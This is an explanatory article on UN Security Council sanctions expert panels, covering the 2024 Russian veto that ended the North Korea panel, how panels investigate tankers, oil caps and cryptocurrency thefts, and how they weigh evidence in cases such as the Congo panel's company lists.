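# UN Security Council sanctions panels of experts and the 2024 end of the North Korea panel

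## Security Council sanctions, their committees and their expert panels

A panel of experts is a small group of specialists that the United Nations (UN) Security Council sets up for a fixed term to investigate how states carry out its sanctions and who breaks them. The panel on North Korea worked from 2009 until 30 April 2024. It ended because Russia voted against a resolution on 28 March 2024 that would have extended it for another year. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members voted in favour and China abstained, according to the UN's record of the meeting, but Russia is one of five countries that can each defeat a resolution alone.

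The sanctions themselves did not change. Davenport (2024) pointed out in *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* that the committee of states in charge of them would continue, and that governments still had a legal duty to apply them. But the UN lost its standing team for finding out whether they did. CSIS, a Washington think tank, wrote in its commentary *Russia’s Veto* (2024) that UN members would now lack a third party to monitor compliance. In September 2026 Russia and China together vetoed the renewal of a second panel, the one on Iran.

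Proposed limits on AI chips (processors built for training or running large AI models) and the computing power they supply would also require someone to investigate breaches, and the states under scrutiny might well have a say in whether those investigations could continue.

### Binding orders and the veto

The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten others that the UN General Assembly elects for two years. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, all 193 member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The General Assembly can mostly only recommend. Article 41 lets the Council order measures short of armed force, and the UN's guide to the Council's committees cites it as the basis for sanctions. A sanctions order might require every government to stop selling arms to a certain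 country or to freeze a certain person's bank accounts. Each government then has to write the order into its own law and enforce it through its own customs officers and bank regulators. Some governments do this badly and others choose not to do it, which is why the Council began sending investigators.

A Security Council resolution on a matter of substance passes if it gets at least nine votes and no permanent member votes against it, as the Ugandan newspaper New Vision (2026) explained. An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. In May 2026 the Council renewed its sanctions on South Sudan with nine votes, the minimum, and six abstentions, including those of China and Russia (UN, 2026). The 2024 draft resolution on North Korea got 13 votes but failed because a permanent member voted against it.

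The veto does not apply to procedural questions, such as whether to put an item on the agenda. *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (Kapoor, 2024), a guide for newly elected Council members, classifies the decision to establish or renew a panel as substantive, so any permanent member can block it.

### Committee, panel and Secretariat

The Council leaves the daily running of its sanctions to committees, one for each regime (the set of measures aimed at one country or armed movement). All 15 Council members sit on every committee, and each committee decides by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. The committee for North Korea is the 1718 Committee, named after resolution 1718 of 2006. It keeps the list of people, companies and ships under sanctions (a decision to add a name is a designation), rules on requests for exemptions and reports to the Council every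 90 days. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* points out that a committee, unlike its panel, has no fixed term.

An elected Council member normally chairs each committee. The chair calls meetings, briefs the Council and handles the casework on listings, so a committee without one works much more slowly. This happened in 2026, when China and Russia refused any allocation of chairs that included the Iran committee. They do not accept that the Iran sanctions, which the Council lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal, came back into force in September 2025. Because members allocate the chairs as a package, the other committees had no chairs either. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported that the elected members were still protesting in August.

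The country holding the Council's monthly presidency has filled in for the missing committee chairs, but only for urgent work. According to the *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's business, committees could not hear from their experts between reports, and many stopped briefing the wider UN membership on the experts' findings. The 1718 Committee still functioned to a limited extent. Britain briefed the Council on the committee's work in February 2026 and China did so in May, two years after the committee's expert panel had closed.

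A panel works under the direction of its committee, but its members are individuals who may not take instructions from any government. According to Kapoor, the experts usually collect information on how states apply the sanctions, investigate reported violations, suggest names for designation, keep the details of listed people and companies up to date, and recommend improvements. They cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Their findings do not bind any state, and the committee or the Council decides whether to add or remove a name.

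A panel may report violations by a state that sits on the committee overseeing the sanctions. According to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026), the Libya panel reported in May 2026 that Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye had breached the arms embargo on Libya. Pakistan was a Council member at the time, so it had a seat on the committee that received the report and, because committees work by consensus, could block any response.

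The fourth participant is the UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff under the Secretary-General. Its Security Council Affairs Division recruits, manages and supports the experts, most of whom work from their home locations, according to a UN (2023) fact sheet. The UN hires them as consultants, usually on one-year contracts, to keep them at some distance from the institution. Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, says the Secretariat provides administrative oversight while the panels have broad independence in their work. A panel therefore answers to its sanctions committee, gets its contracts from the Secretariat, and needs a Security Council vote to continue for another year.

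### How the panels came about

The Council used outside experts before it had any sanctions panels. In 1963 it asked the Secretary-General to set up a small group to examine ways of resolving the situation in South Africa. In its April 1964 report, the group recommended economic sanctions if the country did not meet certain conditions. The Council set up its first sanctions committee in 1968, for Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe). For a long time, it had little more than a committee of diplomats in New York to oversee sanctions, and they read what governments chose to send them.

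This arrangement worked poorly once the Council began imposing sanctions often, in the 1990s. The committees in New York had no good way to tell whether anyone was complying, and the states with the most to report had the least reason to do so. Kapoor describes the International Commission of Inquiry on Rwanda as the first modern response to this problem. The Council created it in September 1995, a year after the genocide, to investigate arms reaching the country's former government forces in breach of an embargo. The Council recommended that the commission have five to ten "impartial and internationally respected persons" as members. Alex Vines, a scholar of African sanctions whom Kapoor cites, judged that the embargo was almost unenforced until the commission began monitoring it.

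The experiment became a model with the Angola sanctions. The Council had imposed sanctions on UNITA, a rebel movement that paid for its war largely with diamonds, but they were having little effect. In May 1999 Robert Fowler, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the Angola committee, asked the Council for two six-month panels to trace UNITA's arms, oil supplies, diamond sales and money. The Council agreed, later merged the two panels, and staffed the combined panel partly with veterans of the Rwanda commission.

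In its report of March 2000, the Angola panel broke with diplomatic habit by naming those it held responsible, including private companies, arms dealers and sitting heads of state such as Gnassingbé Eyadéma of Togo and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso. The panel could not punish anyone, so it relied on embarrassment. The report made enough of an impression that the Council soon set up similar panels for Sierra Leone, Liberia and Somalia, and a monitoring group for Al-Qaida and the Taliban. All of these dealt with civil wars or armed movements. None of the governments the Angola panel embarrassed had a veto. A panel investigating North Korea could not count on this, because the country borders China and Russia, which both have vetoes.

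In June 2024, just after the North Korea panel closed, Kapoor counted nine expert bodies serving ten of the Council's 14 sanctions committees. (One team serves both the Taliban committee and the Islamic State and Al-Qaida committee.) At least eight of the nine were operating in the first half of 2026. According to Security Council Report, Council members met between March and June 2026 to discuss expert reports on Islamic State and Al-Qaida, Libya, Haiti, South Sudan, Yemen, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The eighth was the Sudan panel, whose term ran to 12 October 2026, according to the UN's account of its last renewal. The ninth covers Al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group.

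The expert panels have fixed terms and continue only if the Council renews them. The South Sudan panel's term runs until 1 July 2027, and the UN's meetings summary gives 1 August as the end date for the group on the Congo. The Council unanimously adopted a draft that set 31 August 2027 as the end date for the Central African Republic panel, according to Security Council Report's *Central African Republic* (2026). The Yemen panel's current term ends on 15 December 2026, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2801* (2025).

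The Iran panel was formally restored in September 2025 along with the sanctions, but the Council could not reach the consensus needed to appoint experts, so the panel never added to the number of working panels. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reported that it had gone a full year without experts by the time a resolution to extend it was vetoed on 17 September 2026. The resolution received 11 votes in favour.

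### The sanctions on North Korea

The Council passed ten sanctions resolutions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, most in response to a nuclear test or a long-range missile launch. Russia and China voted for all ten.

| Resolution | Date | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | Bans trade in major weapons and in nuclear and missile goods, and sales of luxury goods to the country; freezes the assets of listed people and companies; sets up the committee |
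| 1874 | June 2009 | Bans all arms exports and nearly all arms imports; sets up the panel |
| 2087 | January 2013 | Adds names to the sanctions list |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Orders states to block money transfers, including bulk cash, that could help the weapons programmes |
| 2270 | March 2016 | Closes the remaining gap for small arms; requires inspection of all cargo to and from the country; shuts North Korean bank branches abroad; restricts coal and iron exports |
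| 2321 | November 2016 | Caps coal exports at 7.5 million tonnes or about $401 million a year, whichever is lower |
| 2356 | June 2017 | Adds names to the sanctions list |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Bans exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood; stops any rise in the number of workers abroad |
| 2375 | September 2017 | Caps refined oil imports at 2 million barrels a year; bans textile exports and, with few exceptions, new permits for workers abroad |
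| 2397 | December 2017 | Cuts the refined oil cap to 500,000 barrels a year; caps crude oil at 4 million barrels; orders states to send North Korean workers home within two years |

Up to 2013 the Council mostly tried to keep weapons parts out of North Korea and stop the movement of weapons money. From 2016 it targeted the country's income as a whole, including the wages that North Korean labourers earned abroad for the state. Investigators then had to establish which port a cargo of coal came from, because coal, unlike a missile component, is contraband only if it comes from North Korea.

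The oil limits are harder still to monitor, because some of the trade is legal. Resolution 2397 requires every state that supplies refined oil to report the amounts to the 1718 Committee every 30 days. The committee adds up these reports to check the total against the cap, so unreported deliveries are not counted. In March 2024, the month of the veto, North Korean tankers carried oil products from Russia's far east to the port of Chongjin. Howell (2024), in *Russia’s veto on UN sanctions monitoring will further embolden North Korea*, called this direct supply a violation of resolution 2397. Someone would have had to follow the ships to establish independently how much oil had arrived.

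The Security Council created the North Korea panel in paragraph 26 of resolution 1874, after North Korea's second nuclear test in May 2009. The Secretary-General appointed up to seven experts, a limit the Council raised to eight in 2013. They wrote two main reports each year, one at midterm and one at the end of the cycle. The draft resolution that Russia vetoed would have made the next two due by 23 August 2024 and 14 February 2025. In the panel's later years, the Council voted each March on whether to extend it to the end of April of the next year. On the day of the veto, the American representative told the Council that its members had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years.

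By then the eight experts were covering a very wide range of subjects. CSIS mentions the nuclear site at Yongbyon, the arms embargo and, most recently, 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies.

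## How a panel investigates

A panel of experts cannot search a warehouse or board a ship. Resolution 1874 urged states and other interested parties to cooperate with the North Korea panel and supply any information they had, but did not require them to. North Korea rejected the sanctions and kept the experts out. The panel therefore relied almost entirely on information that others chose to share and on what outsiders could see, such as ships, buildings and published records.

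The experts have no binding manual. Kapoor describes their working methods, including their standards of evidence, as ad hoc and flexible. *Monitoring UN Arms Embargoes* (LeBrun and Rigual, 2016), one of the fuller inside accounts, is based on interviews with 17 current and former experts, most of them arms specialists. It leaves out sanctions with a nuclear component, so the North Korea panel was not in its sample, but that panel's experts also lacked legal power and had the same kind of contract.

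### From a tip to a letter

A case usually starts with a tip. A government passes on a photograph of two tankers side by side at sea, a newspaper names a front company, or a researcher notices new construction at a port. Governments have the best material, including aerial photographs, customs files and sometimes intelligence, but they decide what to share and may not say how they got it. An expert has to look for evidence to support a government's tip that does not depend on that government.

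Much of that work is writing letters. If the tip concerns a ship, the panel can request the owner's name and the registration papers from the country where the ship is registered. It can ask a port authority when the ship arrived and what it unloaded, an insurer for the policyholder's name, and a bank for the name of whoever paid for the cargo. A good letter requests a particular document, such as the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for a cargo) for a certain voyage, which the panel can check against the port's records. A general question such as "Did you trade with North Korea?" is easier to deny. Even a false answer can be useful if another document contradicts it.

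States often do not answer a panel's requests. The experts whom LeBrun and Rigual interviewed ranked impediments to investigations, such as unanswered requests and governments barring them from particular areas, among their most pressing problems. A panel cannot fine a state for not replying, but it can write again, ask the sanctions committee to press the state, or report that the state did not reply. Asking the committee may not help much if the state or one of its allies is a member. Silence by itself proves little, because a government may be hiding something or its foreign ministry may have too few staff to handle every UN request.

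When a country refuses to provide information, a panel does better to look for someone else who holds it. A sale of fuel leaves records with the seller, the shipowner, the insurer and at least one bank, often in different countries, so another country may still have a copy of the invoice. This works badly for trade that stays between North Korea and one uncooperative neighbour and is paid for in cash or goods.

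Delay also harms a panel's work more than it would a police force's. Recruitment can begin only after the Council has authorised the panel, but the end date stays fixed, so some of the experts interviewed had only seven or eight months of a nominal year to investigate. Under the North Korea panel's draft 2024 mandate, the midterm report would have been due less than four months into the new term. A state could have kept a case out of that report by waiting until the end of the summer to reply. Experts also told LeBrun and Rigual that departing members passed little data to their successors, so a panel could lose its understanding of a slow case when the expert handling it left.

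### What the evidence can show

Much of the North Korea panel's evidence concerned ships. Larger ships on international voyages must carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's name, position, course and identity numbers to help prevent collisions. The crew can switch it off or enter false details, but a gap in the signal may also come from poor reception. The seven-digit number issued under the International Maritime Organization's scheme is a more durable identifier, because it is supposed to stay with a hull for life, even if the ship's name or flag changes.

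| Source | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That a ship or building was at a place at a certain time; sometimes how low a ship sat in the water | What was in the tanks, who owned it, and what happened between images |
| AIS signals | A claimed identity and a track | Whether the identity is true; where the ship went while silent |
| Ship and company registries | The registered owner, directors and address | Who really controls the company |
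| Customs records | The goods, weight and origin that a trader declared | Goods that were smuggled or falsely described |
| Bank records | Who paid whom, when and how much | The purpose of a payment, if the parties disguised it |
| Seized goods | What the item is, and often who made it | Each sale between the maker and the place of seizure |
| Interviews and visits | How a scheme worked; leads to documents | Whether the witness is mistaken or lying |

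Seized cargo gives the firmest physical evidence, but a panel depends on states to seize it and let the experts examine it. In July 2013 Panama stopped the *Chong Chon Gang*, a North Korean freighter on its way home from Cuba. The Panamanians found two MiG-21 fighter jets, 15 jet engines and parts of missile systems under more than 200,000 sacks of sugar. The panel examined the cargo and the ship's papers, which included instructions for making a false declaration at the Panama Canal. Cuba said that it had sent the weapons for repair and expected them back. The panel could not verify this by inspecting the jets, but it concluded that the shipment broke the sanctions anyway and pointed to the effort made to hide the cargo.

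Smaller objects can take more steps to trace. South Korea's navy recovered debris from the rocket that North Korea launched in December 2012, and the panel identified foreign-made components in it. A manufacturer may be able to identify a component's first buyer from its serial number. If that buyer was a distributor who sold thousands of identical parts over the counter, the panel may be unable to trace the component any further.

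Interviews depend heavily on the interviewer. One expert told LeBrun and Rigual, "Technical skills can be learned on the job, but diplomatic skills cannot." Several others put investigative and diplomatic ability ahead of technical knowledge. Arms specialists often seemed to work best alongside a colleague who knew finance or aviation, since the same smuggling network might involve all three. Experts on the African panels also relied on UN peacekeeping missions for help in the field, though the amount of help varied widely. North Korea has no such mission, and the North Korea panel had to make its site visits elsewhere, such as at a foreign port where officials were holding a ship.

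Comparing sources helps only if they are independent. Three newspapers that repeat the same government briefing count as one source. A satellite image, a port record and an invoice are much stronger together, because a smuggler would have to fool three systems run by different people. Some panels rate their confidence in each reported violation according to the strength of the evidence.

The panel often had to infer what was happening inside North Korea. According to Davenport, it judged in its final report that the country had become more self-sufficient in making equipment and components for ballistic missiles. It also reasoned that a move to solid-fuelled missiles would require large quantities of propellant ingredients, and that North Korea "likely remains dependent on foreign procurement" for some of them. This was a reasonable inference, and customs officers could use it to decide what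 to watch for, but it was much weaker evidence than an inspection of a factory's stores would have been.

### Estimating oil deliveries against the cap

The 1718 Committee's total of declared deliveries could not show whether North Korea had kept within its limit of 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year, because North Korean tankers also took on fuel from other ships at sea and nobody reported those transfers. Investigators could see many of the tankers when they returned to North Korea, but could not tell how much fuel they carried.

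The estimate therefore came from a multiplication:

**barrels delivered = number of tanker visits × average capacity × share of capacity filled**

In July 2018 the United States gave the committee an estimate of how much fuel tankers had brought into North Korea between 1 January and 30 May. It had counted at least 89 port visits by tankers that were probably delivering fuel. The tankers would have delivered 759,793 barrels if they were half full and 1,367,628 if they were nine tenths full. Both figures imply a combined capacity of about 1.52 million barrels, or some 17,000 barrels a visit. At that capacity, tankers a third full would have delivered about 507,000 barrels.

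| Assumed load | Barrels in five months | Share of the annual cap |
|---|---|---|
| One third | about 507,000 | 101% |
| One half | 759,793 | 152% |
| Nine tenths | 1,367,628 | 274% |

The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest, although both cover the same ships and visits. Every ten percentage points of assumed load add about 152,000 barrels. Stating the totals to the barrel makes them look far more exact than they are, since the assumed load could easily be off by a fifth.

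The committee faced a narrower question, whether North Korea had passed the cap of 500,000 barrels. On these numbers it had, as long as the tankers were on average at least 33% full. The lowest assumption is almost exactly 33%, so if it is right, removing one or two mistaken visits would bring the total back under the cap. If the tankers were half full, about 59 average visits would be enough to reach the cap, so 30 of the 89 could be mistakes. If they were nine tenths full, 33 would be enough.

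Counting every tanker visit as a delivery could overstate North Korea's imports. A tanker might come in for repairs, or move fuel from one North Korean port to another. It might also carry oil that the supplier had already declared, in which case adding the two totals would count the oil twice. Estimates can also be too low, because cloud, darkness and gaps between satellite passes hide some arrivals. The units make deliveries harder to compare with the cap, which is in barrels, because China and Russia reported theirs in tonnes. A tonne of petrol fills about 8.5 barrels and a tonne of diesel about 7.5, so the number of barrels in a given weight of cargo can vary by more than a tenth depending on the fuel.

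The United States asked the committee to declare that North Korea had reached the cap, which would have required states to stop selling it refined oil for the rest of the year. Russia and China held up the request and asked for more information about the individual deliveries. Because the committee decides by consensus, this was enough to prevent a declaration. The two countries did the same in 2019.

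They had a fair point about the estimate's precision, but it was a much weaker reason to doubt that North Korea had broken the cap. The total falls below 500,000 barrels only if tankers regularly made risky transfers at sea and went home two-thirds empty, or if a large share of the visits had nothing to do with deliveries. In September 2018 the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, used a cautious version of the estimate, telling the Council about at least 148 deliveries and more than 800,000 barrels. That is roughly 5,400 barrels per delivery, close to the one-third assumption. The panel's report of March 2019 concluded that illegal transfers at sea had grown massively and that North Korea was flouting the cap.

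Counting visits can also mislead, because fewer visits by larger ships do not necessarily mean less smuggling. In July 2020, 43 states complained to the committee that North Korea had imported more than 1.6 million barrels in 56 deliveries during the first five months of that year. China and Russia had declared about 106,000 barrels for the same months. There were fewer deliveries than in the same period of 2018, but the estimate averages over 28,000 barrels each, more than the average tanker in the 2018 count could hold, because larger ships had joined the trade.

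### The tanker that borrowed another ship's identity

Sometimes the panel could replace an assumed load with a figure from commercial documents. Its March 2019 report did this for the *Yuk Tung*, a tanker that Japan had photographed beside a North Korean ship in the East China Sea in January 2018. The committee put the ship on its sanctions list in March 2018. Ports were then supposed to turn it away, and careful companies would not knowingly sell it fuel.

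In October 2018 the tanker still took on fuel from another tanker, using the name *Maika* and the identity number of a third ship, the *Hika*. A trader who looked up the number would have found a real ship that was not under sanctions. But the real *Hika* was on the other side of the world, in the Gulf of Guinea off West Africa, so a comparison of the position records exposed the false identity. Photographs help to establish which ship is behind a false name, because a ship's cranes, pipework and bridge are much harder to change than its painted name.

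The panel then followed the sale through the companies involved. The disguise had passed checks by a leading commodity trader, banks in the United States and Singapore that handled the payments, and a British firm that insured one of the ships. The panel learned from their records that the single transfer was about 57,600 barrels, more than a tenth of North Korea's annual allowance, at a price of about $5.7 million.

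This is far better evidence than a count of port visits, but it takes far more work to gather. Documenting one cargo required photographs, tracking data and the cooperation of private firms in several countries. The panel could not do the same for every tanker, so it estimated the scale of the trade from the number of port visits and used cases like the *Yuk Tung* to show how the trade worked.

### Counting stolen cryptocurrency

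In its final report, which the UN published in March 2024 as document S/2024/215, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Seventeen of them, worth more than $750 million, took place in 2023. The panel had not established that North Korea was responsible for all 58.

The amount taken is usually easier to establish, because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a public ledger. Anyone can see how many coins left a company's account and where they went next, whereas the panel would have needed a bank's permission to see an ordinary payment. Specialist firms follow the coins from one account to another and try to keep track of them through mixers, which are services that pool many people's coins to hide which belong to whom.

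Because the ledger does not name the thief, investigators link a theft to North Korea by looking for malicious software or internet servers used in earlier attacks, and for stolen coins that end up in accounts they already associate with the country. Much of this evidence belongs to victims, security companies or governments. In 2022, for example, the FBI attributed the theft of about $620 million from the Ronin network, which served an online game, to North Korean hackers, but did not publish all its evidence. The panel could compare such statements with the ledger and with private analysts' work, but could not seize servers to test them.

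A total built up in this way depends on which incidents the investigator includes and the date used to price the stolen cryptocurrency. For 2022, the panel's March 2023 report cited a South Korean estimate of $630 million and a cybersecurity company's estimate of more than $1 billion, which used prices at the time of the theft. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply that year, which probably explains part of the gap. Large thefts also dominate the total. Ronin alone is about a fifth of the $3 billion, so wrongly attributing one theft of that size would change the total more than wrongly attributing a dozen small ones would.

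In 2019 the panel reported that it was investigating at least 35 attacks in 17 countries, including attacks on banks, and estimated that North Korea had taken up to $2 billion. The panel's 2024 figure is $1 billion higher but covers only cryptocurrency companies, so the difference does not show how much thefts grew or how much North Korea stole between the two reports.

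## What counts as a finding

The 58 cyberattacks in the North Korea panel's final report were allegations, because the panel was still investigating them. Panel reports usually also contain findings and information that the experts pass on without assessing it. A careless reader can easily mistake an allegation for a finding, or a finding for a court's verdict.

Most examples in the table below come from the case of the *Yuk Tung*, the tanker that took on fuel under a false name. The example of a ruling is a judgment of the International Court of Justice (2005), the UN's court for disputes between states, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda.

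| | Who makes it | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Anyone, including governments, companies and witnesses | Japan's photograph of the tanker beside a North Korean ship | Nothing by itself, though experts may look into it |
| Allegation | Anyone who accuses, including the experts in a letter | A claim that the tanker was supplying North Korea | The accused may answer, and a panel may investigate |
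| Finding | A panel | The conclusion that the tanker took on about 57,600 barrels under a false identity | No state has to do anything, but committees, prosecutors and banks may act on it |
| Designation | A sanctions committee, or sometimes the Council itself | The listing of the *Yuk Tung* in March 2018 | All UN members must apply the measure, such as a port ban or an asset freeze |
| Ruling | A court with authority over the state | The 2005 judgment that Uganda was responsible for looting in the Congo | The states in the case must comply, and the one at fault owes reparation |

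A case does not have to pass through these stages in order. The 1718 Committee listed the *Yuk Tung* a year before the panel published its conclusions about the tanker's false identity. A committee can act on a government's evidence without waiting for a panel, and it can also take no action against someone a panel has shown to be a smuggler. *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) notes that committees make the vast majority of designations and that the UN posts a summary of the reasons for each. A designation is a decision to restrict someone, not a measure of how good the panel's evidence was.

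Court rulings are much rarer, partly because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The Congo sued Burundi, Rwanda and Uganda in 1999 over the same war. It later dropped the case against Burundi, and the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over the one against Rwanda, as its *Judgment of 9 February 2022* recounts. UN experts had accused both Rwandan and Ugandan forces of exploiting the Congo's minerals, but the Court ruled only against Uganda and never decided whether the accusations against Rwanda were true.

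A finding often includes both a factual conclusion and a legal one. A state can accept the facts but dispute the legal conclusion, as Cuba did over its fighter jets on the *Chong Chon Gang*.

### The 2006 standards

In December 2006 a working group of Council members proposed how panels should reach their findings. Its report, S/2006/997, starts from the fact that panels are not judicial bodies and do not decide guilt. The group asked panels to rely where possible on authentic documents and on what the experts had seen themselves. It also asked them to verify what their sources told them and to name those sources, though they could withhold a name to protect someone. Panels were also to offer a right of reply, so that a state, company or person could answer an allegation before the panel published it.

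The qualification "where possible" is unavoidable, because an informant inside a smuggling ring may talk only if the panel keeps his name out of the report. But readers then have to trust the panel's opinion of him.

The Council took years to agree on even this much. Earlier packages stalled after some members strongly opposed parts of them, according to Security Council Report's *Working Group on General Issues of Sanctions* (2006). In Resolution 1732, adopted unanimously on 21 December 2006, the Council took note "with interest" of the working group's best practices and asked its subsidiary bodies to take note as well. Although the Council can issue binding orders, the resolution did not require any panel to follow the standards, and it gave companies no way to complain about a panel that ignored them.

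The question was still open in 2015, when the *Compendium* of the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions recommended that panels develop standards for evidence and investigation, with the 2006 report as a starting point. Australia, Finland, Germany, Greece and Sweden sponsored the review. The experts consulted for it wanted clear, public methods in some areas, including evidence, partly because governments might then share more with them. But some warned that standardising their work more broadly would make them less nimble and could compromise their independence.

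### How sure a panel has to be

A standard of proof is how sure someone must be before stating a conclusion. Many criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts often require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Panels have usually described their standards more loosely.

The Angola panel described its methods in four paragraphs of its March 2000 report, according to Ricart's *Due Process of Law in the Fact-Finding Work* (2008). It said it had used only information confirmed by more than one trusted source. Before naming a political leader, it required direct evidence and confirmation from at least two other credible sources. The panel admitted that these rules had kept some important sanctions-breakers out of the report, so absence from it did not clear anyone. Zambia was also missing, but Alex Vines, who had served on the Liberia panel, said this was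 because the report's authors feared giving Angola a pretext to invade.

The Congo panel, which investigated the exploitation of natural resources there, used a lower standard of proof. In its *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2002), it said it had worked to "a reasonable standard of proof" without any power to subpoena testimony or documents. A year later, in *Letter dated 23 October 2003 from the Secretary-General* (2003), it explained that this meant "reasonableness" or "sufficient cause". It named a party if it had information pointing to a prima facie case, which is one strong enough to call for an answer. This is closer to the standard for bringing a criminal charge than to the standard for a conviction.

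The separate group of experts that has monitored the Congo sanctions since 2004 later adopted a firmer rule. Its members wanted at least three independent and reliable sources for any claim they could not support with documents or their own observations.

### Why a second source may add nothing

Rules like these count sources, which works only if the sources are independent. An invented example shows how much difference that makes.

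A panel is checking a tip that a freighter unloaded North Korean coal at a certain port. Based on similar tips in the past, it puts the chance that the tip is true at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A port worker then reports seeing the coal. Suppose port workers report coal in half of the cases where it is there and in a tenth of the cases where it is not. The report is five times as likely if the tip is true, so it multiplies the odds by five.

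A shipping newsletter then publishes the same story. If its reporter got it from a lorry driver who had no contact with the port worker and is equally reliable, the odds rise by another factor of five, but if the reporter only talked to the port worker, the odds stay the same.

**Independent reports: 1/4 × 5 × 5 = 6.25, a probability of 86%**

**One report copied from the other: 1/4 × 5 = 1.25, a probability of 56%**

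Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 such tips, 20 are true and 80 are false. The port worker reports coal in 10 of the true cases and 8 of the false ones, so the report is right 10 times out of 18. A second, independent witness would confirm 5 of those 10 true cases but, on average, fewer than 1 of the 8 false ones.

Sources can also overlap without copying. Two witnesses may share a grudge or have heard the same rumour. If the second report in the example only doubled the odds, the probability would be 71%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the panel had started at 10%, two independent reports would have raised it to 74%, but a report and its copy only to 36%. In the second case, the panel would be publishing a claim that was probably false, even though it could cite two sources.

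It was hard to tell whether the Angola report's sources were independent of one another. As Ricart recounts, the panel drew heavily on videotaped interviews with senior defectors from UNITA, the rebel movement under sanctions. The panel said it had applied its rule about confirmation to them too. But defectors from the same movement may know the same second-hand stories and have the same reasons to please their new hosts. Human Rights Watch complained that nobody had arranged a full transcript of the more than 15 hours of footage, which would have made it easier to compare the accounts. Anonymous sources make the problem worse, because a reader cannot tell whether two of them are repeating the same person.

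### The companies in the Congo report

In June 2000 the Council asked the Secretary-General to set up the Congo panel, during a war that drew in the armies of seven African states. The Council had not yet imposed sanctions on anyone in the country, so the panel could not check whether a company had violated them. It investigated the vaguer question of whether people were exploiting the country's minerals illegally and whether the money kept the war going.

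The panel's October 2002 report ended with three lists, which named 157 companies and individuals in all. The panel recommended financial restrictions for the companies on one list, and financial restrictions and travel bans for the people on another. The third list named businesses that the panel believed had violated the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a voluntary code of conduct from an organisation of mostly rich countries.

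Some businesses on the OECD list were several steps away from the fighting. The UN Panel of Experts later explained that processors of coltan, an ore used in electronics, might not have known what was happening where it was mined, and that the panel had listed these firms to make them aware of their responsibilities. The same report therefore named both firms that had bought metal carelessly and people the panel accused of financing a war.

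Many of those named protested, and some threatened to sue. Uganda's government complained of hearsay and serious factual errors in the report. But according to the UN account of a Council debate, its foreign minister also welcomed what he called the report's confirmation that neither the government nor any of its companies was involved in illegal exploitation.

In January 2003 the Council renewed the panel for six months and told it to talk to the people it had accused. The Council invited those people to send in their reactions for publication and asked the panel to show them, on request, the information connecting them to the trade. It also treated the panel's findings as a reason to investigate further and urged states to do so themselves, through the courts if appropriate, to "clarify credibly" those findings.

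The panel held meetings in Nairobi and Paris. On the advice of UN lawyers, it handed over documents unless doing so would endanger someone, break a promise of confidentiality or expose its internal deliberations. In June 2003 the UN published 58 reactions, four of them from governments, and 119 of the 157 parties eventually responded in some way. In August the UN Security Council (2003) took note of the panel's plan to remove the names of parties with which it had reached a resolution.

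The panel sorted the names into five groups in its final report that October:

- It declared 61 cases resolved and removed them from the lists.
- It reached provisional resolutions with eight parties, which still had to keep promises about how they ran their businesses.
- It sent files on 18 companies to the national offices that handle complaints under the OECD guidelines. They included the diamond company De Beers, according to JCK, a jewellery trade magazine.
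- It referred other companies and individuals to governments for further investigation.
- It listed 38 parties that had never responded, without further comment.

"Resolved" covered very different outcomes. Some companies had admitted that they did not check where their minerals came from, and promised to do better. Several diamond importers had stopped buying from Congolese firms that could not meet ethical standards. In other cases, the panel had changed its mind about companies that had changed little. These firms had worked in the country since before the war, in areas that rebels later held. The panel now concluded that they ran their businesses responsibly and had not directly funded activities that contributed to the conflict.

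The panel still insisted that resolving a company's case did not invalidate the earlier findings. This makes sense for a company that admitted a fault and corrected it. It is hard to accept for a company the panel had just described as acting responsibly, since the reason for listing it had largely gone. Because the panel put all 61 under one label, it did not have to say how often it had been wrong.

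Campaigners were unhappy for the opposite reason. In an open letter quoted at the time by Corporate Watch, a British research group, seven non-governmental organisations called the final sorting of companies "lacking in rigour" and said they saw no sign that many of the cases listed as resolved had been. The panel had not published a proper account of each case, so neither the campaigners nor the companies could settle the matter.

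### The same evidence in court

The Congo relied on the panel's reports in its case against Uganda, along with the report of a Ugandan inquiry under Justice David Porter. The International Court of Justice said it would be cautious with evidence prepared specially for the case and evidence from a single source. It preferred accounts from the time by people with direct knowledge. It gave particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's own side admitted something damaging, and to testimony from witnesses whom experienced judges had cross-examined.

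Under this approach, the Court gave little weight to weak testimony. The Congo alleged that Ugandan troops had joined an airborne attack on the Kitona military base in August 1998, and offered an interview with an airline pilot as evidence. The Court noted that the statement was unsigned, was made more than three years after the events, and came from an interview conducted by an official of a Congolese military security service. It added that even without these faults, the pilot's words could not prove that Ugandan forces had arrived at Kitona, and it held that the Congo had not proved Uganda's part in the attack.

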